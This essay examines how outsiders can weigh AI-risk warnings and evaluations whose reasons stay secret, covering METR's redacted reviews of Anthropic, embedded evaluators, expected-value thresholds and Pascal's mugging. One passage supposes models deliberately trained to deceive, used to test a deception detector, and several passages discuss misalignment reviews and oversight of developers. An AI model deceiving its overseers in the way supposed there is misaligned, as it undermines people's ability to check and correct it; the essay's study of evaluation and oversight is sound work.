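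METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that companies have given it access to models and tokens, which are in effect credit for running them. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of free credits during the OpenAI investigation. Without them, it might not have been able to analyse so many transcripts. But METR also uses tokens from AI companies for its own research, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

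An inspector can see much more in one review than in another, even at the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut parts of it, but made no redactions. The official should give this review less weight than one for which METR had examined the underlying data, even though both bear METR's name.

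METR had much deeper access for the work it published on 5 November 2026. It analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI had probably caused much of the change. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

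METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This time the redactions mattered more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quoted METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The cuts included METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers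 speed up too.

Secret data probably made a real difference to the main finding. Zvi wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The figures for unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. Zvi also wrote that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the team's finding is more convincing, just as approval is more convincing when it comes from a sceptic.

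The official could reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but be less sure that it had doubled. METR's range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and its staff disagreed among themselves. He should be even less sure that the acceleration will continue, since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about that. The finding also did not clearly go against the company's interests, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may have liked hearing that its models were improving quickly.

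### Do inspectors and developers share a community?

METR's staff need developers to give them access, and they often worry about the same dangers as the developers' safety teams. One critic on an online forum doubted that METR was independent at all, pointing out that in 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had recommended about $1.5 million for the organisation from which METR later separated. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time is married to a co-founder of Anthropic.

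Such connections don't show that anyone influenced a review. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident gives more direct evidence of pressure. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outside investigators in future. These concerns had affected "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. METR's candor about the pressure gives the official a reason to trust it, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that pressure.

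METR has also criticised the companies it inspects. It said that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and later that the company had understated how fast its progress was accelerating. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either finding. These criticisms are good evidence that METR can disagree with a developer when it notices a problem, but weaker evidence that it would notice a mistake common among safety researchers.

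Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR might miss the same mistake if, for example, they had all learned to rely on similar tests. METR also read a draft of the internal review while writing its own. This may have helped METR find problems sooner, but it means the official shouldn't count the two reviews as fully independent when they agree.

Someone deciding whether to trust a warning could look for people who have learned to find different kinds of mistakes. A statistician who has never worked on AI might notice a badly designed staff survey, and a fraud investigator might ask who had persuaded employees to change their answers. In one survey Anthropic used, none of the 16 participants' final answers said that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. METR found from another Anthropic document that five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their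 answers after someone followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

Government inspectors can provide another view, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The developer doesn't pay their salaries, though they may still need its permission to test an unreleased model. If they used to work at the same companies and learned the same methods, they may miss the same errors.

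### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies, and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic and other companies separately promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

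In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without the company's approval, although Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

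These terms address several of the problems with earlier reviews. Anthropic can no longer block an unfavourable report, so METR has less reason to soften its conclusions to get them published. Evaluators who can look around for themselves may also find problems that the company didn't mention or hadn't noticed. McCandlish said that METR's November study was separate from this arrangement and had begun well before it, so the heavy redactions in that study don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower powers.

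The new terms do less to prevent shared errors. Six people from one organisation, working together, are more like one thorough inspector than six independent ones. Daily contact with Anthropic's staff may help them understand the company's models, but may also lead them to adopt its assumptions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it looks for qualities including expertise and independence, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. That rule removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

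Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its regulator or send the examiners home, while Anthropic chose to invite METR, so METR's staff may still wonder whether they would lose their access after a very critical report.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. Their staff may notice mistakes that METR would miss. But SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results, so the official can't infer much from SecureBio's silence.

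OpenAI promised a similar scheme, and by November Zvi was referring to its "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*. Before deciding how much their approval adds, the official would want to know who chose them, what they can see and whether OpenAI can stop them from publishing criticism.

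## When is such trust enough to act on?

People often take precautions against things they don't expect. A driver wears a seat belt although he thinks he will get home safely. The official can likewise act on a warning without being certain it is right. If he required certainty, he would ignore every warning whose reasons he can't see. His decision depends on how likely he thinks the danger is, how much harm he could prevent, and what he would have to give up to prevent it.

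### How sure does the hearer need to be?

A simple rule is to act when:

credence × harm averted > cost

Suppose the official can take a step that would prevent 20 units of harm if the systems are dangerous and achieve nothing if they are safe. If the step itself does 1 unit of harm either way, he should take it when his credence that the systems are dangerous is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. If it does 4 units of harm, he needs a credence above 4/20, or 20 per cent. The less harmful step might be another round of tests, and the more harmful one a long delay to the release.

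In the earlier example, after the warning he would put the risk at 13 per cent if he had a low opinion of the researcher and at 32.5 per cent if he had a middling one. Either figure justifies the extra tests, so he can order them without deciding how reliable she is. But he needs to decide that before delaying the release, because only the higher figure justifies a delay.

An action may prevent less harm than the warning describes. If the delay would work only half the time, it would avert 10 units of harm on average, and the official would need a credence of 40 per cent to act. He should also ask where the figure of 20 units came from. If the researcher's secret argument is the only source for both the size of the harm and its probability, one mistake in it could make both too high.

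### Do higher stakes demand better grounds?

Some philosophers think the stakes also affect whether a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. In *Testimony and Epistemic Risk*, Freedman (2014) described two people who hear the same news report of a pilots' strike at British Airways. One has no travel plans, and the other has a ticket to fly to her best friend's wedding the following weekend. Freedman argued that the report could justify the first person in believing there is a strike, but the wedding guest should suspend judgement until she has more evidence. A false belief would harm her more, so she takes a greater "epistemic risk" in accepting the report.

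Pragmatic encroachment is the view that people's practical interests affect what they know or are justified in believing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) gives the example of a host who thinks a sandwich is nut-free, then learns that a guest has a peanut allergy. The evidence about the sandwich hasn't changed, but he may no longer be justified in his belief. Croce and Poenicke's *Testing What's at Stake* defends a similar view of testimony, that the stakes raise or lower what hearers need before they can trust a speaker.

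Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, describes the orthodox view that practical concerns don't affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. On this view, the host knows as much about the sandwich as he did before, but now has a stronger reason to check the label. One critic of pragmatic encroachment suggests that when people say the host doesn't know, they are judging whether he is acting responsibly. The critic also points out that only some experiments have found people less willing to say that someone knows something when the stakes rise.

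The official would be wrong to lower his credence just because the stakes are high, since he would then protect people less when the danger was greater. Suppose he starts at 32.5 per cent and is considering the step that costs 4 units and brings a benefit of 20 if the warning is right. The expected benefit is 0.325 × 20, or 6.5 units, so he should act. If he cut his credence to 15 per cent because the claim was so serious, the expected benefit would fall to 3 units and he would do nothing.

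On Freedman's view, a person can act on a warning without believing it. She wrote that a person's interest in a claim determines only how much evidence they need to justify believing it, and has no bearing on whether it is true. The wedding guest can suspend judgement about the strike and still look up the trains. The official can likewise order tests without believing that the systems are dangerous. He should tell the minister that there is about a one in three chance of danger, rather than that the systems are dangerous.

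High stakes matter just as much when someone offers reassurance. To skip the step that costs 1 unit, the official must be at least 95 per cent sure that the systems are safe. The developer's reassurance in the earlier example reduced the chance of danger from 10 to about 5 per cent, so taking the step and skipping it are nearly equally good choices.

### When to wait for a second opinion

In *Lost in Transmission*, Peet and Pitcovski imagined a patient who has one of two conditions. The treatment for the first is to amputate an arm, and for the second a leg. A respected doctor says it is the first. Another doctor in the next room is ready to give an opinion at no cost. It would be irrational to go into surgery without hearing it.

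The first doctor may have spent a year on the case and have such strong evidence that she doesn't need a second opinion. But the patient doesn't know this, so he isn't as well placed to act as she is. Peet and Pitcovski concluded that, contrary to the inheritance view, a speaker's justification does not simply pass to the hearer. They accepted that the patient could act on the first doctor's word if no second opinion were available.

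The researcher may therefore be right to give up her career over her secret argument, while the official would be wrong to delay a release on her word alone. He should consult an inspector first only if the inspector's answer could change his decision. Suppose the inspector would approve 90 per cent of true warnings and 20 per cent of false ones. The official's credence in the warning would then rise from 32.5 per cent to 68 per cent if the inspector approved it, and fall to about 6 per cent if she refused.

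For the step that costs 1 unit, he has no reason to wait for her answer, because he would still be above the 5 per cent threshold after a refusal and would act anyway. For the step that costs 4 units, a refusal would save him from an expensive mistake. Acting at once has an expected gain of 6.5 − 4, or 2.5 units, while asking her first and acting only if she approves has an expected gain of about 4.1. He should therefore wait, unless the delay would let through more than about a quarter of the harm he could have prevented.

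### Can people exploit a hearer who follows this rule?

The threshold falls as the claimed harm grows, so someone could try to get her way by claiming an enormous harm. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay back many times the amount the next day. Pascal refuses, so the mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to have them and to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

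A warning about AI could work the same way. If someone says her secret argument reveals a danger of 20 million units, the official's threshold for taking a step that costs 1 unit falls to a one in 20 million chance that she is right, and he could hardly be that sure she is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal’s Mugging*, wrote that he had no satisfactory solution. *Notes on Pascal’s mugging* (Branwen, 2009) divides it into two problems, how someone facing such a claim forms his probabilities and how he should treat unlikely events with huge payoffs.

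One reply is that credence should fall as the claimed stakes grow. Early in Bostrom's story, Pascal says there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much smaller chance that he would bring 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, noted that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If a claim ten times as large gets at most a tenth of the credence, nobody can gain anything by exaggerating. The mugger avoids this by getting Pascal to assign the same probability to every possible promise before he hears the number. The official should therefore hear the whole claim before giving it a probability.

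The official has good reason to be suspicious of huge numbers, because someone inventing a threat can choose any number she likes. This reason is weaker when the number has an independent source. If people warn that AI could kill everyone, the number of lives at stake is the world's population, which they did not choose. If the official reduced his credence in proportion to the number of lives at stake, he would also need an extraordinary amount of evidence before he listened to a correct warning about an asteroid.

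Another reply is that there could be many muggers. If a different stranger might give Pascal a vast reward for keeping his wallet, the two remote possibilities could cancel out. Similarly, someone else may tell the official they have a secret argument that delaying the release would cause a catastrophe, perhaps by letting a hostile country get ahead. If he has no reason to trust either person more, and the claimed harms are equal, the two warnings give him no reason to choose one action over the other.

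He can also think about his decision as a policy. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations when he plans for future muggings. The official can also plan for the possibility that people may learn how to get what they want from him. In the earlier example, 130 of 400 warnings were true. If each response used 4 units, acting on all 400 would use 1,600 and avert 2,600 units of harm. But if his reputation for acting attracted another 300 false warnings, the total would rise to 2,800, more than the harm averted. If each response used only 1 unit, the total would be 700, still well below the harm averted.

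This is an argument for limiting the response to an unexplained warning to small, reversible steps. A few weeks of extra tests would do the developer little harm if the warning were false, and might give the official evidence of his own. But some dangers may need a major response before anyone can publish the reasons. The official could reserve major steps for warnings that an inspector has approved, although he would then act too late on some true ones.

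People disagree about whether work on AI risk involves this problem. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* mentions the reply that the case for such work is like the ordinary case for voting, where each person has only a small chance of making a difference. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger in a pub who asks for a pint and supports his request with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic probabilities. The official's 13 or 32.5 per cent is much too high for his case to count as a mugging. It would start to look like one if he thought the researcher was almost certainly wrong and acted only because the harm she claimed was so large.

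### Funding secret work without taking orders from it

A participant in the 2022 "Death with Dignity" discussion suggested that funders give something like academic tenure to people working on dangerous ideas they can't share, based on the insight those people had shown in public. But nobody would have to accept their opinions or follow their instructions when these rested on the secret work. The participant recognised that this might feel strange, because people tend to assume that anyone who deserves such a position also deserves general trust.

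Under the threshold rule, it can make sense to fund a researcher without acting on her warning. Suppose a grant costs 1 unit and the research would be worth 50 if it succeeded. A funder needs only a 2 per cent chance of success. Now suppose the same researcher tells other laboratories to abandon a promising method. Doing so would cost them 10 units and avert a harm of 50 if she were right, so they would need to think she had at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. A funder who thinks she has a 5 per cent chance could sensibly pay her salary and advise the laboratories to carry on.

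The proposal is harder to follow if the research succeeds. The most useful result of the research might be an instruction, such as "do not train a model this way", and the funder would have paid for advice that nobody had to take. Outsiders may also treat the grant as an endorsement, so the researcher could gain influence over them anyway. The funder could say publicly that the grant doesn't endorse her conclusions, and arrange for an inspector to examine any instruction that would be expensive to follow.

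Another participant accepted the idea of tenure but thought that people shouldn't plan around someone's secret without separate evidence for it. This evidence could be a demonstration, a third party's evaluation, or public work that is impressive in the same way.

### What a donor could ask for

*MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* says that MIRI mainly seeks donors who don't need an exhaustive justification of each project. A donor can reasonably give on these terms, as some of MIRI's supporters did when it made its research private. The most he can lose is his donation and whatever good it would have done elsewhere. But he should compare the secret project with the best public one he could fund. The public project may have a similar chance of success, and he can see how it spends the money.

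He could ask for a dated prediction about the project's progress. Suppose he thinks the project has a 10 per cent chance of success, and that 80 per cent of successful projects would reach a certain milestone within a year, compared with 20 per cent of unsuccessful ones. His estimate should then rise to about 31 per cent if the project reaches the milestone and fall to about 3 per cent if it doesn't. He will learn more if an inspector confirms the result, and he can give the money in yearly instalments so that he can stop.

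He could also ask what result would persuade the staff to abandon the project. They could answer, "If we can't make it work on a small model by June," without revealing much about the method. If they can't think of any such result, they may keep spending his money long after the idea has failed.

### What a researcher choosing a project could ask for

A researcher who bases her career on reasons that someone else keeps secret may lose years of work. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi wrote that when he was working on decision theory in 2016, he should have told people he was doing it "mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thought people worried about AI had put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build dangerous systems. He blamed this partly on deference,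 because many people had made the same mistake together.

Tsvi thought they could have kept deferring and avoided the problem by saying openly that they were deferring. Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied the strategic questions and formed their own judgement. Tsvi replied that each question could take a career to master, and that he had been young and new to the field. Dai's advice was at least possible to follow because Yudkowsky had published many of his reasons, but a newcomer can't follow it if the reasons are secret.

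If many researchers rely on the same secret argument, they may also neglect other approaches. Suppose one approach has a 30 per cent chance of working and another has a 20 per cent chance. If a hundred people each choose the first, nobody will work on the second, though the hundredth person might have added much more there. A newcomer should therefore ask how many people have already joined a project for the same secret reason.

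Someone who is asked to trust a warning without hearing the reasons could ask for a demonstration on a harmless problem. If the person giving the warning claims to have a secret method for detecting deception in AI models, she could give him twenty models, ten of which she has trained to deceive. He would have to say which ones, but not how he knew. Correct answers would show that the method works on models like hers, though it might still fail on more capable ones.

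*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), also by Tsvi, recommends finding a weaker claim that you can judge for yourself and that still supports your decision. The newcomer might not know whether the secret argument is right, but she can see that a better test for deception would be useful either way. Tsvi also advises people to say what would make them stop deferring. She could decide in advance to leave if the method fails on the twenty models, which is easier than deciding after three years of work.

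### What an employee could ask for

An employer may ask an employee to carry out a plan without giving reasons. The employee can agree without believing the plan is right, because large projects need people to go along with some decisions they would have made differently. He might tell his manager, "I'll do this because you've asked me to, but the other plan looks better to me." Saying so also helps him remember that he is following an instruction, since people can gradually come to believe something they only meant to assume at work.

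Whether he should agree depends on what the plan would do if the secret reasons were bad. If his manager asks him to pause an experiment for a month, the company can restart it later, but if she asks him to release a model without the usual safety tests, other people could suffer irreversible harm. He should need much stronger assurance for the release than for the pause, and "I can't tell you why" provides very little.

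Secrecy rules can make it especially hard for him to get that assurance. In *Occupational Infohazards*, a contested account of her time at MIRI, former researcher Jessica Taylor wrote that the rules there hid the information she needed to judge whether they were necessary. An employee in this position can't settle the question by having the people who made the rules repeat that the rules are important.

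He could ask for an inspector from outside the management team, preferably chosen by the staff, to judge the plan and the secrecy. He could also ask his manager what would make her cancel the plan, and what she expects to happen by a certain date if her reasons are right. If she says a rival will release a dangerous model by March, he can check in April whether it did. If she won't make any prediction, show anyone the reasons or say when the secrecy will end, he has good grounds to refuse any part of the plan he couldn't undo later.
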